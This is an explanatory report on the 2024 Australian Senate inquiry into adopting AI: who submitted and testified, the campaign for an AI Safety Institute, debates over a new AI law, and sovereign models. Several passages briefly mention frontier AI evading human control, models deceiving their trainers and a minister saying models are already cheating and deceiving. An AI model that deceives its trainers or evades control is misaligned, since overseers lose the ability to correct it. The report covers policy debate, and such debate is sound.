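# Who gave evidence to the Australian Senate inquiry on adopting artificial intelligence, and what they asked for

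## Who gave evidence, and how was it collected?

The Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, set up the temporary Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to examine the opportunities and impacts of AI for Australia. The government was then still consulting on whether AI needed its own laws. The committee listed 245 written submissions and held six days of public hearings. It made five recommendations on elections in an interim report in October 2024 and 13 more in a final report that November. The government replied in April 2026.

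AI safety advocates, technology companies, business bodies, regulators, academics, charities, unions and artists put requests to the same small group of senators within a few months. Many of the requests conflicted. Some groups spoke to the senators in person, while others only sent written submissions.

### Powers, members and terms

A select committee investigates one subject, reports, and then ceases to exist. It cannot make law, and no government has to follow its recommendations. According to the Australian Senate's guide *Senate Committees*, a committee may summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence under oath. Refusing to give evidence is an offence, for which the Senate can fine a corporation up to $25,000, a small sum for Google or Amazon. In practice, committees rarely compel anyone. They invite people, and most come because they want to put a view to parliament. Nobody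 can sue or prosecute witnesses over what they tell a committee.

The committee had six voting members at a time. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. The Australian Senate's *Members* page lists the others as James McGrath and Linda Reynolds from the Coalition, then in opposition, the independent David Pocock, and a second Labor senator (Fatima Payman until 4 July 2024, Lisa Darmanin after that). Varun Ghosh, also Labor, was a participating member, a role that lets a senator question witnesses but not vote.

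No party had a majority, and the members disagreed at the end. McGrath and Reynolds argued in *Dissenting report from Senator the Hon James McGrath* that AI policy should protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without impeding the technology's opportunities. Shoebridge and Pocock sided with the majority but made further requests. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock supported all of the chair's recommendations and wanted some to go further and faster.

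The Senate gave the committee seven terms of reference, which stand at the front of the final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024):

- recent trends in AI, generative AI in particular
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- approaches to those risks emerging in other countries
- ways to adopt AI that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth
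- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions
- environmental impacts

Work and copyright are not on that list, but six of the 13 final recommendations concern workers or creators. Either the senators took up these subjects because of the evidence, or they had their own interest in them.

The committee also defined two types of advanced AI. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, has a wide range of possible uses, including some its developers did not intend. A typical example is a language model that can run a chatbot, write advertisements and translate. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security, for instance by designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale or evading human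 control. AI companies tend to use "frontier" for the newest and most capable models, but the committee's definition depends on how dangerous a model is, so it would exclude a leading model that could not do such harm.

According to the footnotes, both definitions come from a 2022 paper by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The committee's examples follow these definitions only loosely. Its list of "general purpose" systems includes AlphaStar, which plays a single video game.

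### From March 2024 to April 2026

People had a little over six weeks to make written submissions. The committee accepted them until 10 May 2024, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI*, and hearings began on 20 May.

The final report was due on 19 September, but two days earlier the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could see how generative AI affected the United States election on 5 November. The interim report on AI and democracy came out in the meantime. After the election, the committee concluded that AI appeared to have had no significant effect on it, although there had been plenty of ordinary disinformation, some of it from Russia.

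Australian governments have undertaken to respond to committee reports within three months, but the response to this inquiry took sixteen. The Australian Government (2026) tabled it on 1 April 2026, after a federal election and four months after releasing a National AI Plan, so ministers were answering the committee with a policy they had already settled.

### Submissions, hearings and questions on notice

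A submission is a written statement to the committee, which numbers it and usually publishes it. Submissions are the best guide to what a group wanted, because the group had time to choose its own words. Anyone could send one, so most came from people and organisations with a stake in the subject or a strong view on it, which makes submissions a poor guide to public opinion.

Senators question witnesses at hearings, and Hansard, the official transcript, records the exchange. Questioning can expose a weakness in a witness's position or a reluctance to answer. Senate rules protect public servants from having to give opinions on policy, so departmental testimony is good evidence of what the government was doing but not of what officials thought it should do.

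Witnesses answer a question on notice in writing after the hearing, either because they did not have the answer at the time or because a senator sent the question later. The Australian Senate's *Submissions and additional information*, the first appendix to the final report, has 59 such answers, 48 to questions from the hearings and 11 to questions that senators sent in writing. The Attorney-General's Department supplied nine, CSIRO (the national science agency) seven, and Google, Amazon and Meta 14 between them. Written answers are useful for figures and points of law, but they also give a company's lawyers time to go over the wording. Pocock complained that these three companies had not been forthcoming, on paper or in person, about subjects including their training data.

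### Who wrote

The table classifies each of the 245 entries once, by the name on the list. A person who signed with an institution counts under the institution. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, which represents journalists, actors and musicians, counts as a union, and CSIRO counts as a government body. Another reader would classify a few entries differently, so the figures are approximate.

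| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Named individuals | 73 |
| Universities and research bodies | 35 |
| Creative, media and copyright bodies | 25 |
| Government bodies | 22 |
| Technology companies and their lobby groups | 21 |
| Other business and professional bodies | 21 |
| Civil society, including AI safety groups | 21 |
| Unions | 10 |
| Health bodies | 7 |
| Name withheld | 9 |
| Confidential | 1 |

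The number of entries does not match the number of contributors. The Australian National University and its centres and staff account for six entries, while five screen-industry bodies share one (number 177). Two people, James Newton-Thomas and Shumi Akhtar, each appear twice, once alone and once with a co-author. More than seven entries come from the health sector, because two of the ten unions represent nurses.

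The final report contains some errors and needs checking against its appendices. The committee reported 245 "public" submissions, although number 245 is confidential. It dated the interim report to October 2023, five months before the committee existed, but FBC News' *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* (2024) covered the release on 11 October 2024. Reynolds, a Liberal, is listed as a Labor senator in the printed membership list.

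The committee wrongly cited the submission of the Tech Council of Australia, a technology lobby, as number 37, which could mislead a reader about who asked for what. The Tech Council's submission is number 74, and number 37 came from the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Pocock credited a request for a copyright register to the Music Council of Australia, which is in neither appendix.

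### Who appeared

The first hearing, in Canberra on 20 May 2024, was mostly for public bodies and researchers. CSIRO's witnesses included the director of its National AI Centre, which promotes the adoption of AI. Senators also heard from Chief Scientist Catherine Foley, the Australian Electoral Commission, the Human Rights Commissioner, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, the Gradient Institute (a research body) and three groups from the Australian National University.

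The committee sat in a Sydney hotel on 21 May, its only day outside Canberra. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, sent its chair, Joe Longo, and the Australian Council of Trade Unions sent five people. Two industry lobby groups, the Tech Council and the Australian Information Industry Association, also appeared, along with the think tank Per Capita and academics from two Sydney universities.

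Creative workers and lawyers gave much of the evidence on 16 July. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance brought members from music, acting and journalism, and the Australian Association of Voice Actors sent its president. Three rights organisations, the Law Council of Australia and several academics also appeared. Adobe, which makes design software and its own image generator, was the only technology company to appear that day.

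The list for 17 July is the longest, with 17 organisations and private witnesses. Six smaller technology firms and the software company Atlassian gave evidence about business. The other witnesses covered the environment and health, and included energy and conservation researchers, a supercomputing centre, Parks Australia, medical researchers, nurses and doctors.

On 16 August senators questioned Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The two AI safety witnesses, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors Policy and Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence, also appeared that day. Sadler asked for an AI Safety Institute, a government body to study the risks of the most advanced models. The other witnesses that day were officials from the Attorney-General's Department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Digital Transformation Agency, which together handled much of the policy in dispute. Meta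 was the only witness at the last hearing, on 11 September.

Technology companies and their lobby groups wrote about 9 per cent of the submissions but made up roughly a quarter of those who appeared at the hearings (14 of 55 organisations and private witnesses). Of the 73 entries from named individuals on the submission list, only one came from someone who also testified, the academic Alysia Blackham. Some witnesses had no submission on the list, including four of the six smaller firms that appeared on 17 July.

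Several important submitters did not testify. One was OpenAI, which wrote submission 51 and makes ChatGPT, the committee's usual example of generative AI. Another was the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. No other general employers' body appeared, so the lobby groups that spoke for business in person all came from the technology industry. Anthropic is not listed as a submitter or a witness, although the committee described its model Claude among the systems then in public use. The appendices do not record invitations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic declined to appear or the committee never asked them.

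### Elections, health and the environment

Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, told the first hearing that the Australian Electoral Commission had neither the legal tools nor the technical capability to deal with false AI-generated content about voting. *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the main chapter of the Australian Senate's interim report, explains that a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) that misrepresents a candidate's views does not break the electoral act if it carries the proper authorisation and does not mislead people about how to vote. Rogers did not want the power to judge political truth, which he thought would risk the commission's neutrality. He pointed to measures used abroad, including compulsory watermarks on AI-generated electoral material.

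The committee recommended only voluntary watermarking codes in time for the next election. It left a possible ban on political deepfakes to a review due before the election after that, for the 49th Parliament. The Australian Government reported that a federal taskforce had judged that AI did not interfere with the delivery of the 2025 election.

Health witnesses were keener on AI than most, and also wanted more regulation of it. The president of the Australian Medical Association expected it to transform care, and the college that represents radiologists warned in writing that failing to adopt it carried risks for patients too. Researchers at the Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values feared that automation would erode clinicians' skills. The Department of Health cited a system that was worse at detecting melanoma on darker skin because its developers had trained it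 mainly on fair-skinned patients. The Senate committee reported broad agreement in *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* that existing regulation could not manage such risks, but none of its 13 recommendations is specific to health. The health department reviewed the rules itself and published the result in July 2025.

Lack of data was the main difficulty for witnesses on the environment. The Australian Senate's *Impacts of AI on the environment* includes estimates that data centres use around 5 per cent of Australia's energy, rising to between 8 and 15 per cent by 2030. Google put data centres' share of global greenhouse emissions at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, while Science and Technology Australia, which represents scientists, put it at 1 per cent. Part of that gap may exist because Google counted only cloud and very large centres.

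The AI scholar Kate Crawford asked for public reporting of energy and water use, with regular independent audits. Dylan McConnell, a private witness, warned that planning for the electricity grid had not allowed for the fastest growth forecasts. The committee agreed that complete information was "critical" but did not recommend compulsory reporting. It asked instead for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to AI infrastructure. The government is now working with the states to write voluntary principles for data centres. Another Senate committee has since begun an inquiry into the subject, and the responses include the Climateworks Centre's *Submission to the artificial intelligence and data centres inquiry and report consultation*.

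## What did AI safety advocates ask for, and what did they get?

The AI safety advocates mainly wanted the government to set up an AI Safety Institute, with staff able to test the most advanced models. The committee's majority did not recommend one, but the government announced one about a year later. It was given slightly less money than the lowest figure the advocates had suggested, and no power to regulate.

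### The case for an institute

Good Ancestors Policy is a charity that develops and lobbies for policies on long-term problems. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, also coordinates Australians for AI Safety, the campaign through which more than 40 AI experts sent a joint submission. The charity's submission (105) and the experts' submission (96) therefore shared an organiser and are not fully independent.

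Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the charity's summary of its submission, describes two main dangers. One is misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The two need different remedies, because restricting who can use a model helps against misuse but does little to prevent loss of control.

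Good Ancestors' proposed institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on the safety of frontier models and work with similar bodies abroad. Sadler told the August hearing that he wanted it to follow "the UK model". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise". The British institute is not a regulator, but it lets ministers ask their own experts what a new model can do instead of relying on the company selling it.

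Australia already had a National AI Centre, and the 2024 budget set aside A$21.6 million to move it from CSIRO into the industry department. Sadler praised the centre, but pointed out that its work on adoption competed with safety. It mainly helped smaller businesses use AI and worked to build an Australian industry. It also did some safety work, including the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, but that standard advises organisations on using AI well. The centre's listed functions did not include testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

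Good Ancestors also wanted the government to use BICON, its system of biosecurity import conditions, to require screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking those orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. This could help even without controls on AI, because someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs the material. An import rule would not cover DNA made in Australia, though.

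Good Ancestors' summary lists no binding duties on the developers of frontier models. An institute like Britain's depends largely on companies cooperating, and the DNA rule would apply to a different industry. Good Ancestors did tell senators that the public wanted compulsory audits of AI before release, which ranked second among respondents' priorities in a University of Queensland survey. By March 2025, Sadler's campaign was asking outright for an Australian AI Act.

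Senators wanted more detail than the hearing allowed, so Good Ancestors sent five written answers at the end of August 2024, jointly with Harmony Intelligence, the company of the other safety witness, Soroush Pour. David Pocock had asked about the funding and structure of an institute and about regulating deepfakes. David Shoebridge had asked for a legal comparison of how the Canadian and EU AI acts would apply in Australia, and for advice on dealing with a government whose AI work crossed several departments. Tony Sheldon had asked about workplace participation. *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the chapter of the final report that discusses an institute and the foreign laws, cites none of these answers.

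### Differences among the supporters

Pour's company tests frontier models for AI developers and governments. He told senators that the next generation of models could pose "grave risks to public safety", according to an August 2024 press release from Australians for AI Safety, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. He also said that an institute would help create a powerful new export industry. His company is in that industry, so it stood to gain, and he probably knew more about testing models than most witnesses.

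Sadler also made the economic argument that Australians would be slow to adopt AI unless the government could satisfy them that it was working to make AI safe. In January 2025, Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* suggested spending A$8–50 million a year on an institute, and compared this with the A$45–600 billion a year that AI adoption might bring by 2030. If those figures are right, an institute would pay for itself even if it sped up adoption only very slightly. But this assumes that it would speed up adoption at all. Many people worry about AI because of scams, privacy or their jobs, and testing models for dangerous capabilities would not do much about those.

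The joint submission focused on Australia's absence from international work on AI systems that "approach or surpass human-level capabilities". Its signatories wanted Australia to learn from and contribute to that work before something went wrong.

Hunter Jay, a software engineer who co-founded a fruit-picking robotics company, warned much more bluntly in *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk* that on current trends AI could kill everyone on earth before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. He was worried about a later system that could copy itself and was more capable than people at nearly every task. He did not think the systems of 2024 could kill everyone. Developers train models by reinforcing the behaviour they want, and Jay cited serious doubts that this would still work on a model clever enough to deceive its trainers.

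Jay wanted an institute that worked only on these problems. It would develop ways to align powerful models (make them act on the values and goals that people intend) and assess models and methods from elsewhere. It would also work with other countries to prevent models that failed assessment from being released anywhere in the world. That goes much further than the evaluation, research and partnerships in Good Ancestors' summary. Some government would need the legal power to block a release, and the leading developers are all outside Australia. Jay thought a bill then before California's legislature was the best effort so far, but the state's governor vetoed it that September.

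Jay agreed with Sadler about the National AI Centre, which he thought might face a conflict of interest because it promoted current AI systems.

The committee also listed the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, the group Ready Research and the researcher Peter Slattery as supporters of a body to oversee or evaluate AI. The same list includes supporters from outside the safety movement, such as the IT company Infosys and a university research centre, in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024). The grouping is loose because it could cover both a regulator and a safety institute that does not regulate.

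Digital Rights Watch questioned this attention to extreme risks. Its submission referred senators to analysis that treats the "so-called existential risk" as a distraction from harms already occurring. But Good Ancestors had already urged the government, in an earlier consultation described in its *Safe and responsible AI*, to deal with misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as "rogue AIs". The objection applies more strongly to Jay, who called deepfakes, spam and pornography comparatively small problems and wanted an attitude closer to the regulation of nuclear weapons. An institute with a small staff would have to choose which risks to work on, so the disagreement mattered in practice.

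Microsoft was the most commercially important supporter. Lee Hickin, its AI technology and policy lead for Asia, told the August hearing that safety institutes were appearing in Britain, the United States, Japan and Korea, and that Australia could join their network. He saw "not just a need, but a value" in Australia being represented, and praised its researchers. But he described a network for investing in "learning, development and skills", which a company can support without giving up much. His testimony is good evidence that Microsoft would work with an institute, but he said nothing to suggest it would accept one that could hold up a product.

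### What the polls can show

The advocates relied heavily on opinion polls. Australians for AI Safety cited the University of Queensland for the claim that 80 per cent of Australians thought AI risk was a global priority, and the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, for the claim that more than half thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Its press release did not give the sample sizes or the poll questions.

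Both samples were large enough for a national poll. The Queensland researchers surveyed about 1,100 adults online in early 2024, and Lowy polled about 2,000 that March, but their questions were quite different. The Queensland researchers asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of *extinction* from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, wording taken from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, and it is easy to call something a priority when no other priority has to give way. Lowy asked people to weigh risks against benefits, and got a much narrower majority.

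*AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025) reports that the Queensland survey also found nine in ten people supported a new government regulatory body for AI. This figure is the closest to a policy request, but the institute the advocates wanted would not have been a regulator, and Australia did not get a regulator.

Together, the polls are decent evidence that Australians were worried about AI and wanted the government to do more. They provide little evidence of how much people cared about AI compared with, say, housing costs, and almost none on whether the government should create an institute, a regulator or a new law. Few respondents are likely to have had a view on how a government should test frontier models.

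### Had Australia already promised an institute?

Australia and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Good Ancestors told the committee that by signing, Australia had committed to developing safety policies and evaluation tools, supporting an international research network and cooperating more closely with other nations. An institute would help with all of these, but Australia could have done them through CSIRO or the universities.

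The advocates' stronger claim was about the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. Australians for AI Safety wrote that the participants, including Australia, had "committed" to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The declaration contains the second phrase but no such commitment. Its signatories expressed support for one another's existing and ongoing efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", so a government could sign it without planning an institute of its own.

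The claim got stronger over time. In May 2025 the campaign wrote that Ed Husic, the industry minister until that month, had "promised" in Seoul that Australia would create an institute. It had also begun to describe Australia as the only signatory without one. That is true only if the European Union's AI Office counts for Germany and Italy, which signed separately and had no national institutes. The advocates were right that Australia was lagging behind countries it likes to compare itself with, but they were wrong, at least on the text of the declaration, to present this as a broken promise.

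### From the committee to the 2025 election

The committee accepted much of the advocates' description of the danger, and a passage on catastrophic risks in its final report draws on Good Ancestors' submission. But the institute appears only briefly, in a discussion of auditing, and the majority left it out of its conclusions and recommendations. The majority preferred to legislate, and recommended that the law class general-purpose models as high-risk. It was therefore willing to go further on binding duties than the requests in Good Ancestors' summary.

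After hearing in August what Britain and Canada spent on their AI safety institutes, Pocock said that an Australian one seemed "very doable". In his additional comments, he quoted Sadler on the National AI Centre and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. According to the campaign, neither major party took a position.

Australians for AI Safety continued its campaign with an open letter on 24 March 2025, before the federal election, asking the next government for an institute and an AI Act. The letter's supporters included Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who writes about existential risk. It compared AI with aviation, where people fly because they trust the safety system. The campaign also launched a scorecard of parties' and candidates' policies on AI safety, and later reported that tens of thousands of people had used it.

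Hundreds of people had signed the letter by 14 May, when it went to Tim Ayres, on his first day as industry minister, and to the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) tied the campaign's requests to the government's productivity agenda. It cited a KPMG study in which only a third of Australians trusted AI and 78 per cent wanted stronger regulation. An accompanying white paper from Good Ancestors suggested that Australia host the next AI summit.

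Sadler also made a security argument that year in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, noting that Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute without much change to its priorities. He thought Australia could use that name too, because malicious use and loss of control were "fundamentally national security issues".

### The institute that Australia got

The government included an Australian AI Safety Institute in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It is hard to tell how much the campaign influenced this, since allied governments had been setting up their own institutes. In late 2025, Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that they were excited about the institute but feared that too much red tape would put off the best candidates.

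In its reply to the committee, the Australian Government put the institute's funding at A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The institute will monitor and test frontier models, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and work with the international network of similar bodies. It "will not be a regulator", but will advise the existing regulators, who will continue to enforce existing laws. The government created the institute without the new law, which is roughly the opposite of what the committee's majority had recommended.

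Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads the institute. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that she spoke about its plans at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026. Conroy intends to work both on harms that Australians, especially marginalised people, already face and on frontier risks. The institute had begun a project with the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) interact. It was also working with CSIRO on alignment. The institute is close to what Good Ancestors asked for in 2024, and its work includes some of the research that Jay wanted.

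The budget is the main complaint. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who was also the lead author of the university centre's 2024 submission, asked whether it was enough for the speed of AI development and the range of problems. Weatherall gave the Australian figure as A$29.4 million, slightly below the official one, and compared it with these:

| Country | Funding for its institute |
|---|---|
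| United Kingdom | about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review |
| Canada | about A$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | about A$11 million a year |

Australia's official figure averages about A$7.5 million a year, just under the A$8 million at the bottom of Good Ancestors' range. Canada spends about A$10 million a year, but its population is almost 50% larger, so Australia spends slightly more per head. The British figure is far higher. Whether Australia needs a similar budget depends on what its institute is for. A few million dollars a year can pay for a team that interprets other countries' tests and advises regulators, but it will cover little of the work if the team has to run demanding tests of every important model itself. Speakers at the July forum strongly supported a much larger budget.

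In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* (2026), Jay was glad to have an institute but thought the government still did not understand the risks. He complained that the government had failed to address either misuse of highly capable models or loss of control. He considered the institute slow to arrive and too small, and wanted it to do technical research and policy work as well as evaluations.

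Jay was partly right. The Australian Government did address misuse, though in little detail. It expected AI to "amplify and reshape" national security risks, and reported that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. It did not mention screening synthetic DNA. Jay's criticism holds on loss of control, because the government promised in its response to test frontier models but did not discuss the possibility that people might be unable to control one.

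Ministers have since spoken more plainly. Charlton told the July forum that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and described the institute as a national testing capability. The following month the government agreed to another parliamentary inquiry. On 20 August three opposition spokesmen welcomed the government's support for their proposal to set up a committee on AI drawn from both houses (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*).

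## Did witnesses want a new AI law, existing law or more investment?

Witnesses mostly agreed that Australia should regulate AI according to its risks, but disagreed about whether that needed a new law. Some human rights and university groups wanted a law like the European Union's AI Act. Business groups and the big technology companies mostly wanted the government to adapt existing laws first. Others thought Australia's larger problem was investing too little in AI. The committee's majority recommended a new law, but the government has kept to existing ones.

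### What the government proposed

The government published its own proposals, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), in September, when only Meta had yet to testify. Every other witness had therefore testified without seeing the options that the committee eventually chose between. Public comment on the proposals closed four weeks after they were published. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, reported that the government had published 275 responses by 17 October, more than the number of submissions on the committee's list. The committee also drew on some of these responses.

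The department proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. A system could be high-risk because of how it was used. Organisations would have to consider the risks to people's human rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups such as First Nations people, and to the economy, society and environment, then judge how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

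The department also proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, whatever its intended use, because nobody can foresee everything such a model might do. It asked for views on narrower options, such as covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations.

The guardrails would require organisations to:

1. publish who is accountable for compliance, and how
2. identify and reduce risks
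3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee it and intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content
7. let people challenge its use or results
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
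10. certify that they comply

These duties would apply to developers and deployers (organisations that use a system to provide a product or service). Developers of general-purpose models would also have to test them for dangerous capabilities. The safety advocates wanted a government institute to do this testing.

There were three options for making the guardrails law:

- **Option 1:** add them to existing laws, one field at a time
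- **Option 2:** pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it
- **Option 3:** pass a new AI Act for the whole economy

All three options would have made the guardrails compulsory, so a witness who preferred existing law was not necessarily asking for option 1. Adapting a law could mean much less than adding ten duties to it.

### The case for a new law

The Human Rights Law Centre wanted a law similar to the EU AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, puts specific duties on high-risk ones and leaves most others alone. The centre particularly liked the Act's requirements that developers document their systems and make AI-generated content identifiable, and considered this transparency essential for public oversight. The Regional Universities Network also liked the Act, partly because it let low-risk AI "operate freely".

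Joe Longo, the chair of the corporate regulator, leaned towards more regulation but did not know what form it should take.

The department itself gave some of the best evidence for changing the law. It pointed out that many existing laws assume that a human makes the decisions. If a biased CV scanner rejects a job applicant, discrimination law already applies, but the applicant may not know that AI was involved, and will struggle to prove bias without information about the training data. It may also be unclear whether the employer or the developer is responsible. Few Australian rules apply to the developer at the training stage, when it could have prevented the problem. But this supports the guardrails more than an AI Act, because options 1 and 2 could fill many of the same gaps.

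Two research bodies that gave evidence also had people advising the department. According to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), the government's expert group included Kimberlee Weatherall and two other professors from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, along with Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute. The group agreed that AI differs enough from other software to need its own regulatory response.

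### The case for existing law

DIGI, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, told the committee that existing rules covered many uses of AI. It wanted the government to consider clarifying and strengthening those rules before passing any AI law. The Financial Services Council warned against adding red tape where an industry already had its own regulation, and the public broadcaster SBS thought a separate law could duplicate existing rules. The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body, recommended a review of how well company, privacy and consumer law could deal with AI.

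Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay also wanted to start with existing laws. She told the first hearing that discrimination law already covers new technology, and that the government should adapt such laws where appropriate, then add specific regulation for the gaps. Her approach could still lead to an AI Act if the gaps turned out to be large. The order matters more to industry, because reviewing every relevant law first could delay a new one for years.

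The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry was worried about overlapping laws. It noted that the EU AI Act and Europe's data protection law both apply when AI uses personal data, so businesses could face duplicate requirements. Australia could have had the same problem because it was reforming its own Privacy Act at the time.

The Australian Senate committee reported that support for adapting existing law came particularly from the big companies developing general-purpose models. Some of them also objected to classing all these models as high-risk, partly because compliance would be burdensome. The Tech Council was more accommodating on definitions, and supported using principles together with a list of examples. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) suggested a whitelist of beneficial uses, such as cybersecurity, that would not count as high-risk. That exemption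 could be generous, because attackers can often use the same tools that defenders use to find flaws.

Some universities had reservations about the details. The University of Sydney said in its *USYD response to proposed mandatory AI standards* that treating every system that uses a general-purpose model as high-risk would catch low-risk uses, including some of its own chatbots. It asked whether the government meant to cover everything built on these models or only the models themselves. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) wanted the guardrails put into legislation that built on existing laws and enforcement.

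### Who would check compliance?

The Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, wanted a body to audit both companies and government. Most of the AI industry is overseas, so the group thought Australia should hold companies to their claims about their products instead of trying to regulate the industry itself, an approach it compared to food safety. An audit body could also update its checks as models improved, whereas requirements written into law might soon be out of date.

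An auditor would be useful to a hospital or bank that has to rely on a supplier's word. But if the auditor only checks companies' claims, a company can avoid much of the scrutiny by claiming very little. The auditor may also need legal powers to see information a company prefers to keep private.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wanted a central regulator, and ADM+S also supported a body to oversee AI. Such a body would have had work to do under the guardrails, which would have required organisations to keep records and certify their compliance. The department did not settle the details of enforcement, because they would depend on the legal option the government chose.

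### Was missing out the bigger risk?

Simon Bush, who heads the Australian Information Industry Association, argued that Australia's larger risk was missing out on AI. Walsh shared this worry but also wanted a regulator.

The economic estimates were large and not very independent. Microsoft's Steven Worrall told senators that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy. The dollar figure is the top of the A$45 billion to A$115 billion range in a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council. The department used the range in its proposals, and the Coalition senators used Worrall's figures to argue against red tape.

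Business and research groups proposed different ways to get these benefits. The Chamber of Commerce suggested voluntary standards, investment in skills and research, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre and Curtin University's data science institute wanted significant public investment, because Australia was spending little compared with other countries' national AI programmes.

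Sadler argued that an institute would speed up adoption by increasing public trust, and supporters of regulation could argue the same for a law. The government had found in 2023 that low trust was partly why Australian businesses were slow to adopt AI. But a law that mainly added paperwork could slow them further. By April 2026 the government reported that 40 per cent of small and medium businesses had adopted AI, without a new law. Widespread adoption therefore didn't require a law, although more firms might have adopted AI with one.

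### Should Australia build its own model?

Many submissions called for "sovereign capability", but they did not all mean the same thing by it. CSIRO defined it as Australia's ability to use technology to meet its needs without any foreign inputs. For AI, those inputs include computers, data storage, skilled workers and datasets. Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute said a "sovereign" model could be one that a government controls for its own secure use, one trained on national data for national purposes, or one built from scratch in Australia. A foreign model running on secure government computers could meet the first description but not the last.

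Anton van den Hengel, who chairs the Kingston AI Group, made the strongest case for building a large language model. He thought the model would be a "subsidiary benefit", and that the main reason to build one was to create the infrastructure for an Australian AI industry. He also feared that foreign AI products would disrupt industries such as mining and agriculture and send their profits overseas, as Google and Uber had done elsewhere.

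CSIRO, too, was worried about dependence on a few foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or withdraw a product. It saw scope to build more models in Australia with Australian data, but noted that having the skills to manage foreign models could sometimes be enough.

Monash University doubted that any Australian project could compete with the large technology companies. It wanted Australia to campaign for an open model built by an international group of governments and public scientists. The Australian Research Data Commons warned that a model that was not globally competitive would not deliver the expected benefits. Davis advised against a "moonshot-style effort" and wanted the government to commission an independent study first.

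Van den Hengel and Davis disagreed mainly about whether Australia knew enough to start building its own models. Van den Hengel wanted public money to support private companies building models for commercial reasons, not a government-built model. Davis listed many possible benefits of an Australian model, including better privacy and a better grasp of Australian law and language.

CSIRO gave the committee cost estimates for training a new model and for adapting an existing one to Australian data. OpenAI had not disclosed what hardware it used to train its recent ChatGPT models, but outside estimates put it at about 10,000 chips. At eight Nvidia H100 chips per server, that would take 1,250 servers, each costing about A$450,000. Adapting an existing model would take far fewer chips.

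| | Build a new model | Adapt an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 400 |
| Servers | 1,250 | 50 |
| Cost of servers | A$563 million | A$22.5 million |
| Estimated total | approaching A$1 billion | about A$100 million |
| Share not spent on servers | about 44 per cent | about 78 per cent |

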